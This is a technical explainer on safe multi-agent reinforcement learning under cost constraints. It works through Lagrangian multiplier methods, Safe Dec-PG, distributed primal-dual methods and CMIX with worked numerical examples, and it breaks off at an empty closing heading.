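# Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning with cost constraints: the main methods and how they fail

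## Cost limits for several learning agents

Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to earn reward while keeping some kind of harm below a set limit. The agents may be cars at a junction, robots in a warehouse, or controllers that each move a few joints of one simulated robot. Researchers call the harm "cost", which can mean collisions, time spent above a speed limit, or units lost in a simulated battle.

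Researchers look for the highest reward among behaviours whose expected cost stays under a limit, and they have to find it while all the agents are still changing. A designer could instead subtract cost from reward and let the agents maximise the difference, but a limit is usually easier to state than the right amount of reward to subtract for each collision. The designer has to choose that amount beforehand, and a bad guess makes the agents either reckless or too cautious.

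### One agent and one limit

At each time step t an agent observes the state s_t of its surroundings, takes an action a_t and receives a reward r_t. Its policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s, and learning consists of changing these probabilities. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to make the expected return large:

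J_R(π) = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … ]

Here E is an average over the chance events in both the policy and the surroundings.

Many training methods use the advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Here V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards, and Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent begins with action a. The advantage measures how much more return an action leads to than the policy's actions do on average in that state. Policy-gradient methods make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

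A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c_t at every step and a limit d on the expected total cost, J_C(π). The problem is then:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A policy is feasible if it stays within the limit. Cost has its own value and advantage functions, and a positive cost advantage means that an action does more harm than usual. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) defines the feasible set for several costs as the intersection of the sets that satisfy each limit, so adding a limit can shrink the feasible set but not enlarge it. The limit applies to expected cost, so a policy is feasible at d = 10 even if half of its episodes have a cost of 0 and the other half have a cost of 20.

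### Several agents

For teams, Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, wrote the problem as a constrained Markov game. Each of n agents has its own policy and picks its own action, and the joint actions determine the reward and the next state. The agents choose independently, so the joint policy is a product:

π(a|s) = π^1(a^1|s) × π^2(a^2|s) × … × π^n(a^n|s)

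All agents share one reward. Each agent i also pays a cost c^i and has a limit d^i, and a feasible joint policy satisfies

J_C^i(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t c^i(s_t, a_t^i) ] ≤ d^i for every agent i

(Gu and colleagues allow several costs per agent, which changes nothing essential.)

In this formulation, an agent's cost at each moment depends on the state and its own action. Other agents affect its later costs by helping to determine the next state. Gu and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light. Other cars may be in no immediate danger of hitting a pedestrian, but the traffic that follows can soon create that danger. They also mention two cars that enter an unprotected junction, unaware of each other.

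An example with invented numbers shows why the junction is a problem for learning. Suppose each car enters independently with probability 0.2, and a collision happens when both enter. The collision probability is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the limit is 0.1. The first car considers raising its probability of entering to 0.4. If the other car's policy stays the same, the collision probability rises to 0.08, which is allowed. The second car makes the same calculation, both cars update, and the collision probability becomes 0.16, which is above the limit. Each car's calculation was correct for the other car's old policy, but both policies changed at once. MACPO, one of the two algorithms in Gu and colleagues' paper, deals with this by keeping every agent's change small. An agent's measured cost can also rise during training while its own policy stays the same, because other agents' policies are changing.

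### What a limit covers

Two research groups can both report a cost of 8 under a limit of 10 and mean quite different things.

Methods differ in whether they define costs for each agent or for the whole team. In Gu and colleagues' game, each agent has its own cost and limit. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) uses the mean of the agents' costs as a team cost with a single limit, and *SafeDiSTL* (2026) defines one non-negative cost for which all agents share responsibility. A limit on the mean can hide one agent's high cost. For example, four agents with costs of 40, 0, 0 and 0 have a mean cost of 10 and meet a limit of 10, though the first agent's cost is four times that limit.

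An average constraint limits the cost accumulated over an episode or over time, while a peak constraint must hold at every step. In the simulated-robot tasks that Shmueli and Shperberg use, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and every step above a speed threshold costs one unit. An average limit of 25 would let the robot speed for 25 steps in a row, but a peak constraint would forbid even the first. The probabilistic constraint, which Gu and colleagues list in their review, falls between these two. It requires the total cost of an episode to stay under the limit with at least a stated probability. If the limit were 10 and the required probability 90%, it would reject a policy whose episodes cost 0 or 20 with equal chance.

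Discounting can change the result a lot. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 enters the discounted total with a weight of about 0.0066, so a robot that speeds only late in the episode looks almost harmless. Gu and colleagues discount both reward and cost. Shmueli and Shperberg discount the reward but limit the plain sum of costs, and so does *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated hands play the piano. The plain sum is closer to what most people mean by a number of collisions. However, Shmueli and Shperberg acknowledge that it creates a mismatch in their algorithm, because the policy update uses discounted cost while the limit applies to undiscounted cost.

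The best feasible policy is well defined when all agents share one reward. If each agent has its own reward, the designer must specify whether the aim is the largest total reward or an equilibrium, which is a joint policy where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

The last choice is where the learning happens. A simulator gives the training program access to everything, and centralised training with decentralised execution uses this access. During training, a critic (a network that estimates future reward or cost) receives information about all the agents. Each agent's policy receives only what that agent will observe when it acts, and the critic is no longer needed after training. This method suits team costs because the risk of a collision, for example, depends on the positions of two agents, and a critic that receives both can estimate it. But it gives the agents no way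 to agree on a choice when they act.

Agents can also train without a central critic, either by exchanging parameters with their neighbours over a communication network, as in Safe Dec-PG, or by learning entirely on their own. *Decentralized Policy Optimization* (Su and Lu, 2022) cites studies in which independent learners came close to or beat centrally trained ones on several benchmarks. Those were ordinary cooperative tasks, though, and the junction example suggests that a cost limit makes independent learning harder. Decentralised training does not in principle rule out any kind of limit, and *DePAint* (2023) is a decentralised method that handles peak and average constraints together.

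### A price on cost

Most of the algorithms turn the constrained problem into an unconstrained one by charging the agents for cost. They use the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

where λ is the multiplier. To see why this represents the original problem, fix a policy and imagine an opponent who picks λ to make L as small as possible. If J_C is above d, the bracket is positive and the opponent can push L down without end by raising λ. If J_C is below d, any positive λ would increase L, so the opponent picks zero and L equals J_R. A policy that does well against this opponent must therefore be feasible, and the best such policy has the highest return among the feasible ones.

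In practice the algorithm alternates. It improves the policy for the current λ, using A_R − λA_C (reward advantage minus priced cost advantage) in place of the ordinary advantage. Then it moves λ downhill on L. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so a downhill step of size η gives

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d))

The max stops λ from going negative, which would reward the agents for harm. Researchers call this a primal-dual method, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation. A single team cost needs one multiplier, but if agents have separate limits, each limit needs its own. When the agents in a team act independently, even the best multiplier can fail to produce the best safe policy.

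Suppose d = 10, η = 0.05, λ starts at 0, and six successive policies have expected costs of 30, 26, 18, 11, 6 and 4.

| Update | Cost of current policy | Cost minus limit | Multiplier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | +20 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 26 | +16 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 18 | +8 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 11 | +1 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 6 | −4 | 2.05 |
| 6 | 4 | −6 | 1.75 |

The first of the six policies was the worst, and it was trained with λ at zero, so cost carried no penalty. λ then peaks at 2.25, when cost has already fallen to 11, close to the limit. After the sixth update, cost is 4, far below the limit, but λ is still 1.75, almost what it was when cost was 26. If cost stayed at 4, λ would take six more updates to return to zero, and until then the agents would give up reward to avoid harm that the limit permits. Once λ falls, the agents pursue reward more strongly and cost rises again.

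The lag comes from the form of the update. As long as the multiplier λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past excesses over the limit, so it depends on the whole history and only slightly on the present policy. Engineers call this integral control. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) made the connection and showed a robot task with a limit of 200 in which cost and multiplier kept oscillating a quarter of a cycle apart. This matches the table, where the multiplier peaks as cost crosses the limit.

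The tendency to oscillate can be derived. Stooke and colleagues follow an analysis by Platt and Barr from 1988, for a constraint that must hold with equality. Let x be the policy's parameters, f the quantity to minimise (here, minus the return) and g the excess of cost over the limit. In continuous time, training follows

x′ = −∇f − λ∇g and λ′ = αg

Differentiating the first equation and inserting the second gives

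x″ + A x′ + α g ∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This equation also describes a weight on a spring, with A acting as friction. The last term pulls the policy towards the limit. If A is positive definite (friction in every direction), the system settles on a solution that meets the constraint, but it may swing back and forth across the limit before settling. A is not guaranteed to be positive definite for a neural network.

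A larger η makes the multiplier λ respond faster. In Shmueli and Shperberg's test on a simulated two-legged robot with a speed-cost limit of 5, raising the step size tenfold cut the final cost from 18.2 to 4.6 but reduced reward by 25%. The size of this trade-off is uncertain because there were only three runs per setting and results varied widely. Even an immediate response doesn't prevent violations. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) derive the exact best multiplier for a fixed policy: zero when cost is below the limit and the maximum allowed value when cost is above it. Adding a quadratic term in λ smooths the jump, but the penalty still starts only after a violation.

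Stooke and colleagues added two terms to the multiplier, one for the current excess over the cost limit and one for how fast cost is changing, which damped the oscillation in their tests. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) still identifies the multiplier's lag behind policy changes as a problem, and proposes another controller.

Delays also have other sources. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs for these methods have relied on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, which means many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. In Shmueli and Shperberg's system, four parallel processes collect episodes using the parameters they last received, so the multiplier can be updated using costs from a policy that the learner has already replaced.

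The running total does offer one guarantee. Every update raises λ by at least η times the excess (it may raise it by more, because of the max), and summing over K updates shows that the average cost exceeds the limit by at most

(λ_K − λ_0) / (ηK)

In the table, the six costs average 15.83, which is 5.83 over the limit, and 1.75 / (0.05 × 6) is also 5.83. If λ levels off while training continues, this average excess shrinks to zero or below. Shmueli and Shperberg prove a result of this kind for measured team cost. They note that it does not bound the number of violating episodes or show that the policies settle. An average over the whole of training is also weak evidence about the policy that is finally deployed.

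### When the limit is zero

The multiplier handles a limit of zero worst, even though "no collisions" is a natural limit to set. If costs are never negative and d = 0, then J_C − d is never negative, so the update can never lower λ. The multiplier equals its starting value plus η times all the cost the agents have ever incurred, including the cost of mistakes they made before they were trained. With the same six costs as before, λ would go 1.5, 2.8, 3.7, 4.25, 4.55, 4.75, and would still be rising at the point where it had started to fall in the earlier example.

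The multiplier can still stay small. Shmueli and Shperberg set a zero limit on units lost in StarCraft battles, where teams almost always lose at least one unit, so the multiplier necessarily rose throughout. Because their step size was tiny, it had reached only between 0.025 and 0.54 on five battle maps after 100,000 steps. The designer must therefore choose between a small step, which may leave the multiplier too low for the whole run, and a large step that can't be undone. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) observes a similar build-up whenever the limit is tight and the starting policy is unsafe. Its controller replaces the running sum with a weighted average in which old violations gradually fade.

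A zero limit also removes the difference between average and peak constraints. Non-negative costs can average zero only if every cost is zero, apart from events of probability zero. A policy with zero expected cost is therefore safe in every state it reaches. *AutoCost* (2023) makes this point about single agents, and it also holds for a team cost. Gu and colleagues warn in their review that a bound of zero can lead to very poor reward. This is not surprising, because any chance of a mishap makes a policy infeasible.

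### Four failures to look for

A final score does not show whether agents broke the cost limit during training. Stooke and colleagues distinguish the standard CMDP, which requires only the final policy to meet the limit, from a stricter standard that requires every policy during training to meet it too. Patel and Truong (2026) apply the cost budget at evaluation in *Co2PO*. Which standard is right depends on whether the agents learn in a simulator or on real robots, where crashes do harm. In one of Shmueli and Shperberg's experiments, two agents jointly controlled a simulated four-legged robot with a speed-cost limit of 25. The average cost was 83 after 800,000 steps and 17 after a million, so the final figure alone would not show the earlier violation.

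The final policy can also break the limit. Under a limit of 0.2, the same robot's final policy had a cost of 24, more than a hundred times the limit. More training, a faster multiplier or a different method might have helped.

Unstable training is harder to identify. Cost, reward or the multiplier may oscillate, or runs of the same algorithm may end far apart, so whether the method meets the limit depends on when training stops. In Shmueli and Shperberg's runs on the two-legged robot, with a cost limit of 25, the average cost was 22 after 700,000 steps, 38 after 800,000, 4 after 900,000 and 17 after a million. Some of this variation may be sampling noise, since each average comes from about five episodes in each of three runs, and the multiplier did not oscillate.

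Agents can also meet the limit by giving up on the task, for example by standing still to avoid speeding or colliding. Shmueli and Shperberg ran MACPO on ten StarCraft maps with a cost for moving units that come too close to one another. After a million steps, it had zero cost on three maps but had won no battles there. One measurement is not enough to tell whether such a team has abandoned the task or has not learned it yet. On the four-legged robot with a limit of 25, MACPO had a cost of 0.2 and a reward of 268 after a million steps. Shmueli and Shperberg attributed the low cost to the robot not having learned to move yet. After ten million steps, the reward was 798 and the cost had risen to 10.5.

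## Safe Dec-PG: agents that learn over a communication network

A central critic needs every agent's rewards and costs, but some teams have no computer that could collect them. *Decentralized Policy Gradient Descent Ascent for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed Safe Dec-PG (safe decentralised policy gradient) for such teams. Each agent exchanges messages only with its direct neighbours in a communication network.

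Every agent observes the full state and all the actions. Rewards and costs are private, so only agent i observes its own reward, cost and limit d^i. The team looks for a joint policy that solves

maximise (1/n) Σ_i J_R^i(π) subject to J_C^i(π) ≤ d^i for every agent i

Lu and colleagues write each constraint as a lower bound on an accumulated safety score, for example one that grows with the distance to the nearest agent. Reversing the signs turns this bound into an upper limit on cost.

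An agent's cost can depend on every agent's action at that step, whereas in Gu and colleagues' game it depends only on the state and the agent's own action. This makes private costs an obstacle. If agent 3 keeps crowding agent 1, agent 1's cost rises. Agent 3 may be the one that has to change, but it never observes that cost.

### One iteration

Let θ be the list of all the parameters of all n policies. Each agent i keeps its own copy of the whole list, θ_i, and the copies have to agree in the end. From its private reward and cost, agent i can form its own Lagrangian:

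L_i(θ_i, λ_i) = J_R^i(θ_i) − λ_i (J_C^i(θ_i) − d^i)

The team should improve the average of these Lagrangians, but no single agent can compute that average. Safe Dec-PG therefore gives each agent a second list of numbers, the tracker y_i, to estimate its gradient.

An iteration begins with averaging and a policy step. Agent i takes a weighted average of its own copy and its neighbours' copies, then moves along its tracker:

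θ_i ← Σ_j W_ij θ_j + β y_i

The weight W_ij is zero if agents i and j have no link. The weights an agent gives out must sum to one, and so must the weights it applies.

Next comes the gradient estimate. The agents run their policies K times for T steps. For each step, agent i multiplies its reward by the gradient of the log-probability of all the actions up to that step, so an action gets credit only for rewards at that step or later. It treats its cost in the same way, subtracts λ_i times the cost gradient from the reward gradient, and updates its tracker:

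y_i ← Σ_j W_ij y_j + (new gradient of L_i − old gradient of L_i)

Finally, agent i updates its multiplier. This step needs no messages:

λ_i ← max(0, (1 − ρμ) λ_i + ρ (J_C^i − d^i))

Here ρ is the step size and μ is a small number that shrinks during training. With μ = 0, this would be the ordinary multiplier update. A positive μ subtracts a fraction of λ_i at each update, so under a steady excess e over the limit, λ_i approaches e/μ. The subtraction also lets λ_i fall when the limit is zero, which the ordinary update can't do, though this effect fades as μ shrinks.

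In this example, three agents form a line, with agent 2 linked to agents 1 and 3, which are not linked to each other. Under a common rule (Metropolis weights), agent 2 gives weight 1/3 to each of the three copies, while agents 1 and 3 each give 2/3 to their own copy and 1/3 to agent 2's. The table shows a single parameter, for example one that sets how readily agent 2 enters a crossing, with β = 0.1 and invented values.

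| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy at the start | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy after averaging | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Tracker | 3 | 0 | −6 | −1 |
| Copy after the policy step | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Tracker after averaging | 2 | −1 | −4 | −1 |
| Change in own gradient | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| New tracker | 1 | 0 | −4 | −1 |

Averaging cuts the gap between the largest and smallest copies from 6 to 2 and leaves the mean at 3. The policy step then moves the mean by 0.1 × (−1), the step size times the team's average gradient, even though no agent has computed that average. Agent 3's tracker of −6 pulls agent 2's tracker down from 0 to −1 during averaging. Agent 1 has no link to agent 3, so agent 3's tracker can affect it only in the next iteration, through agent 2.

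If each agent followed its own gradient instead, agent 1 would keep pushing the parameter up and agent 3 would keep pushing it down. With a fixed step size, their copies would never agree. The trackers prevent this because their mean equals the mean of the current gradients, but only if each tracker starts at its agent's first gradient. The pseudocode in Lu and colleagues' paper starts the trackers at zero, which works only if the first update adds the whole gradient rather than a difference.

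### What the convergence theorem covers

Lu and colleagues measure progress by a gap with three parts:

gap = ‖(1/n) Σ_i ∇L_i‖ + (1/n) Σ_i |λ_i − P(λ_i + J_C^i − d^i)| + (1/n) Σ_i ‖θ_i − θ̄‖

P moves a number to the nearest point between zero and a cap λ_max, and θ̄ is the mean of the copies. A point where the gap is zero is called stationary, which means that the copies agree and no small change to the policies or the multipliers gives a first-order improvement.

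The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The gradients of the Lagrangians, and the costs themselves, change smoothly with the parameters.
- The network is well connected, meaning that the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix W is below 1.
- Rewards, costs and the gradients of the log-probabilities are bounded.
- Some policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition), and no multiplier exceeds λ_max.

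Let β and μ shrink like 1/√r at iteration r, and let the run length T grow at least like log N, where N is the number of iterations. Then the expected squared gap is at most of order

log(N)/√N + σ²

where σ² is the sampling variance of the cost estimates. If the number of runs per iteration, K, also grows like √N, the second term shrinks as fast as the first. Apart from the logarithm, reaching a gap of ε takes about 1/ε⁴ iterations. Lu and colleagues list 1/ε⁶ and 1/ε⁸ for two earlier centralised methods for problems of this kind.

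That figure counts only iterations, and the number of runs grows faster. Halving the gap takes 16 times as many iterations with 4 times as many runs in each, so 64 times as many runs in total. The bound applies to an iteration drawn at random from all of training, and the proof makes early iterations more likely to be drawn than late ones, so the bound doesn't directly cover the final policy.

Lu and colleagues point out that adding agents does not slow the rate, which holds if the second eigenvalue stays the same. In a long, thin network, the eigenvalue rises as agents are added. For three agents in a line it is 2/3, so disagreement eventually shrinks by a third in each averaging round. For ten it is about 0.97, so disagreement eventually shrinks by only about 3% per round.

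At a stationary point, where the gap is zero, every agent meets its limit as long as every multiplier is below its cap. This follows from the second part of the gap. Suppose an agent has a limit of 10, a cost of 13, a multiplier of 2 and a cap well above 5. P leaves 2 + 3 = 5 unchanged, so the agent contributes |2 − 5| = 3 to the gap, which is its excess cost. But if the cap is 5 and the multiplier has already reached it, P reduces 5 + 3 = 8 to 5, so the agent contributes nothing even though its cost is still 3 above the limit.

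This can happen even when Slater's condition holds. In a convex problem, the condition would keep the necessary multipliers finite, so a high enough cap would do no harm. But neural-network policies make the problem non-convex, so training can stop at an unsafe joint policy where every small change worsens the penalised objective, even if a quite different joint policy would be safe.

A small gap is an even weaker guarantee, because its second part is an average over agents. With ten agents and a gap of 0.5, one agent could be 5 units over its limit while the other nine comply. The theorem also does not bound violations during training, which starts with all the multipliers at zero.

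### The navigation experiments

Lu and colleagues tested Safe Dec-PG on a simulated navigation task. Five agents each had to reach their own landmark, and they could move left, right, up or down, or stay put. An agent's reward rose as it approached its landmark, and agents that collided each received −1. The safety score rose with the distance to the nearest other agent, and each agent had to keep its accumulated score above 0.8. The discount factor was 0.99, and each gradient estimate used ten runs with a horizon of 20 steps.

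The comparison method, DSGT, used the same kind of gradient tracking without constraints. Safe Dec-PG reached a much higher average safety score and a similar reward. Lu and colleagues then varied the test:

- With a floor of 1.4, Safe Dec-PG had a higher safety score and slightly more reward than a centralised method without constraints.
- With a floor of 1.2, it performed almost as well as a centralised version of itself.
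- With ten agents on a random network and a floor of 1, it again had a higher safety score than DSGT, and somewhat more reward.

These results show that the constraint term changes behaviour and that communicating only with neighbours did little harm in this task. They are much weaker evidence that the agents met their limits. Lu and colleagues report no collision counts or violation rates, during or after training. Their curves show the safety score averaged over the agents, so an agent could be below the floor even when the curve is well above it.

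The task is also easy for a constrained method. Collisions already reduce the reward, so keeping a distance helps agents both earn reward and satisfy the constraint. Lu and colleagues suggest that the constraint works like prior knowledge about avoiding collisions, which would explain why it did not reduce the reward. A task in which the fastest route was also the dangerous one would be a better test of the trade-off between reward and safety.

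The short horizon is another problem. At a discount factor of 0.99, the first 20 steps account for only about 18% of the total weight in an infinite discounted sum. If the task continues past step 20, the multipliers respond to only a small part of the cost that the constraint is meant to limit.

### Does agreement force the agents to act alike?

Gu and colleagues object that consensus amounts to parameter sharing between neighbours, which can rule out good solutions. Parameter sharing means that several agents use the same policy, and this can greatly reduce the team's reward. Suppose two cars reach a junction and the team earns 1 if exactly one of them enters. With separate policies, one car can always go while the other always waits, so the team always earns 1. If both must enter with the same probability p, the team earns 2p(1 − p) on average, which is at most 0.5. Limiting the collision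 probability p² to 0.1 lowers the maximum to about 0.43.

The objection is mistaken as a criticism of the mathematical problem, because the agents have to agree on the whole list of policies, which can contain a different policy for each agent. In the junction example, both cars would store "car 1 goes, car 2 waits". *DePAint* also uses full copies of the list.

The published algorithm is less clear. In the conference version, Lu and colleagues compute agent i's gradient from the probability of its own action only. If θ_i is the full list, that gradient is zero for every other agent's parameters, so agent 1's private cost could never change agent 3's policy. The formula in their later copy, which has an appendix, avoids this by using the joint action. The description of the experiments doesn't settle the matter. Each agent has a network with 20 inputs and 5 outputs, enough for one agent's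 five actions. If the agents averaged just that network with their neighbours, they would have ended up sharing a policy, and Gu and colleagues would be right about the experiments. Kahe and Kebriaei, whose method comes next, also read what is evidently Safe Dec-PG as a method for homogeneous agents whose policies converge.

Full copies avoid the restriction but make the messages long. A network of the size used in the tests (20 inputs, layers of 30 and 10 units, 5 outputs) has 995 parameters, so a full copy for five agents has 4,975, and the tracker is the same length. With ten agents, the number of inputs would also double, and each copy would have 15,950 parameters.

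Gu and colleagues' second objection, high variance, is stronger than their first. Each agent's gradient estimate contains the randomness of all the agents' actions, and Safe Dec-PG subtracts no learned baseline to reduce it. The multiplier increases the variance further because it scales the noise in the cost gradient along with the gradient itself. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that estimates from single runs can vary widely, and in their theorem the remaining error disappears only as K grows. *DePAint* raises the same objection and adds momentum to smooth the estimates.

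### Sharing the multipliers instead

In *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (Kahe and Kebriaei, 2024), each agent keeps only its own policy parameters, but averages its critic weights and multiplier estimates with those of its neighbours. The constraints require the team's long-run cost, averaged over all the agents, to stay below a shared limit b.

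At each step, agent i observes the state, everyone's actions and its own two costs, one to minimise and one that counts towards the limit. It adds the second, priced by its multiplier estimate, to the first and uses the sum to update its critic. After averaging critic weights with its neighbours, it has an estimate of the long-run consequences for the whole team. It then changes its own policy according to how much better its chosen action was than its average action, given what the others did. The multiplier update comes last:

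λ_i ← P( Σ_j W_ij λ_j + η (G_i − b) )

G_i is a running average of agent i's own constraint cost. Suppose b = 0.2 and three agents have costs of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. The team average is 0.3, which is above the limit, but agent 2 would lower its multiplier if it used only its own data, because its cost is below 0.2. Averaging the multipliers corrects this. Their mean rises by η × 0.1, as it would if one computer had all three costs, provided that P doesn't cut anything off. However, as with any constraint on a team average, agent 1 can stay at 0.5 if the others make up for it. Safe Dec-PG would not allow that, because it has a separate limit and multiplier for each agent.

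Kahe and Kebriaei prove that the agents' multiplier estimates converge to one another with probability one. They also prove that the policies converge to an equilibrium when the multipliers are fixed and the critic is linear in chosen features. The proof requires the critic to update fastest, the policy more slowly and the multipliers slowest. In Safe Dec-PG, the multipliers eventually update faster than the policy, because the policy step shrinks while the multiplier step ρ stays fixed.

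Kahe and Kebriaei acknowledge that the multiplier form of the problem can have a different solution from the original, and they derive an upper bound on the resulting loss. Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues identify the same difficulty in constrained Markov potential games. *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (2025) continues this line of work, with autonomous driving as one motivating case. The two earlier methods both assume that every agent observes the full state and every other agent's action. This would be hard to meet in driving, where a car can exchange parameters with nearby cars but cannot see one hidden behind a lorry.

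## CMIX: value factorisation with peak and average constraints

*CMIX* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2021) applies centralised training with decentralised execution to teams that face peak and average constraints together. With this kind of training, a car that cannot react to another car hidden behind a lorry can still learn to slow down near lorries, because its training program has information about both cars. CMIX agents learn how valuable each action is and compare these values when they act, whereas Safe Dec-PG changes the probabilities of actions directly. The technique comes from *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018), which has no constraints.

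### Individual values and the team value

Ten agents with five actions each have 5^10, or nearly ten million, joint actions. That is too many to compare at every step. QMIX gives each agent i its own value function Q_i, which depends only on that agent's observations and actions. A mixing function f combines the individual values into a team value:

Q_tot = f(Q_1, …, Q_n; s), with ∂f/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

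The condition on f means that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. So if each agent picks the action with its own highest value, the joint action has the highest team value. The ten agents find this joint action by comparing 50 individual values, and after training they need neither f nor the full state s.

The mixing function is a neural network with no negative weights. Other small networks compute these weights from the full state, using absolute values to keep them non-negative. The state can therefore affect the team value, Q_tot, in any way, but a higher individual value can never reduce it. Training moves Q_tot towards the target r + γ max Q_tot, where an older copy of the networks computes the maximum over joint actions at the next step.

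An earlier method, value decomposition networks (VDN), adds up the agents' individual values. Rashid and colleagues compared VDN with QMIX in a game where one agent first chooses a branch. In one branch, every joint action earns 7. In the other, the four joint actions earn 0, 1, 1 and 8. A monotonic function can fit those four payoffs, but no sum of individual values can. VDN estimated the best of them at only 6.51, so it chose the branch worth 7.

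QMIX can't represent every task either. Suppose two cars meet at a junction and the team earns 1 if exactly one of them enters. Car 1 should enter if car 2 waits, and wait if car 2 enters. But if Q_1 is higher for entering than for waiting, a monotonic f can't give entering a lower team value, whatever car 2 does. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that this limit applies to any task in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment.

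### From constraints to margins

Liu and colleagues express every constraint as a margin that must not fall below zero. If the limit on average cost is 0.3 per step, for example, the margin at each step is 0.3 minus the cost. With J peak constraints and K average constraints, a policy must satisfy

c_j(s_t, a_t) ≥ 0 at every step t, for j = 1, …, J

E[ Σ_t γ^t r_k(s_t, a_t) ] ≥ 0, for k = 1, …, K

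CMIX also turns the return into an average constraint by giving it a floor δ:

E[ Σ_t γ^t (r_t − δ(1 − γ)) ] ≥ 0

The discounted sum of δ(1 − γ) is δ, so this requires an expected return of at least δ.

To remove the peak constraints, Liu and colleagues add a penalty to the reward and to each r_k. In theory, the penalty is zero when the agents meet every peak constraint and minus infinity when they break any. A policy with any chance of breaking a peak constraint would then also fail all the average constraints. Training can't use an infinite penalty, so the algorithm subtracts a constant C for each broken constraint. *CMIX* cites *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (2019) among earlier work that used such penalties for single agents.

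The penalty can make the value of one agent's action depend on what the others do, which is a problem for QMIX's monotonic mixing function. Suppose two cars each earn 1 for entering the junction, but if both enter they collide, which breaks a peak constraint and incurs the penalty C = 10. Without the penalty, the team earns 0, 1 or 2 depending on how many cars enter, which a monotonic function can represent. With the penalty, the team gets 2 − 10 = −8 when both enter. Entering is then good for one car only if the other waits, and QMIX's mixing function cannot represent this.

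After these changes there are K + 1 average constraints, and CMIX looks for the policy that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. If some policy keeps every margin at zero or above, the solution to this max-min problem does too. The best policy may choose actions at random. If one action has margins of 3 and −1 and another has −1 and 3, the smallest margin is −1 for either action, but choosing each half the time gives an expected margin of 1 on both constraints. Each CMIX agent therefore computes a probability for each action instead of always taking the one with the highest value.

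The floor δ has to be right as well. If it is too low, the agents can meet it without earning as much as they could, and if it is too high, no policy can meet every constraint. Liu and colleagues update it at each step:

δ ← εδ + (1 − ε) r_t / (1 − γ)

Here ε is a number between 0 and 1, so δ follows the agents' current return. When average costs are comfortably within their limits, the return usually has the smallest margin, so the agents try to increase it. When a cost gets too high, its margin becomes the smallest, so they try to reduce it. CMIX has no multiplier, so it avoids the lag of an accumulated penalty, though δ and the value estimates also take time to adjust. Liu and colleagues expect this search to find the best δ, but they don't prove that it does.

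### When each agent's choice is wrong for the team

In QMIX, individual choices agree with the team's choice for one value at a time. CMIX gives agent i a separate value Q_i^o for each margin o. The team should maximise min_o f_o(Q_1^o, …, Q_n^o), but each agent acts alone and can maximise only the smallest of its own values, min_o Q_i^o.

In an invented example, two agents can each specialise or share the work, and a mixing function adds their values. In each pair of numbers, the first is the return margin and the second is the safety margin.

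| Division of credit | Agent 1 specialises | Agent 1 shares | Agent 2 specialises | Agent 2 shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 4) | (1, 1) |
| B | (2, 2) | (−1, 3) | (2, 2) | (3, −1) |

Under division A, both agents share, because the smallest margin is 1 for sharing and 0 for specialising. The team gets margins of (2, 2), although it would have got (4, 4) if both had specialised. Under division B, both agents specialise. But A and B give the same team totals for all four joint actions, so a training loss that depends only on team totals has the same value for both divisions.

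Liu and colleagues therefore add a second loss, the gap loss:

L_gap = ( min_o f_o(Q_1^o, …, Q_n^o) − g(min_o Q_1^o, …, min_o Q_n^o) )²

The function g returns the smallest output of the mixing functions for the same inputs. Training minimises the usual value error plus β times L_gap. When both agents specialise, the gap loss is (4 − 0)² = 16 under A and zero under B, so it favours B. When both share, the two values are reversed. Whether the gap loss leads to the better choice therefore depends on how often each joint action appears in the training data.

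CMIX has two versions. CMIX-M has a separate mixing network for each margin, and CMIX-S uses one network for all of them, with a matching gap loss. In the blocker game described below, a large enough β made training more stable and improved the final results, especially for CMIX-M. In the larger routing task, the gap loss improved CMIX-S, but a larger β made CMIX-M worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that CMIX-M's extra parameters make it harder to train at that scale.

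### The blocker game and the routing task

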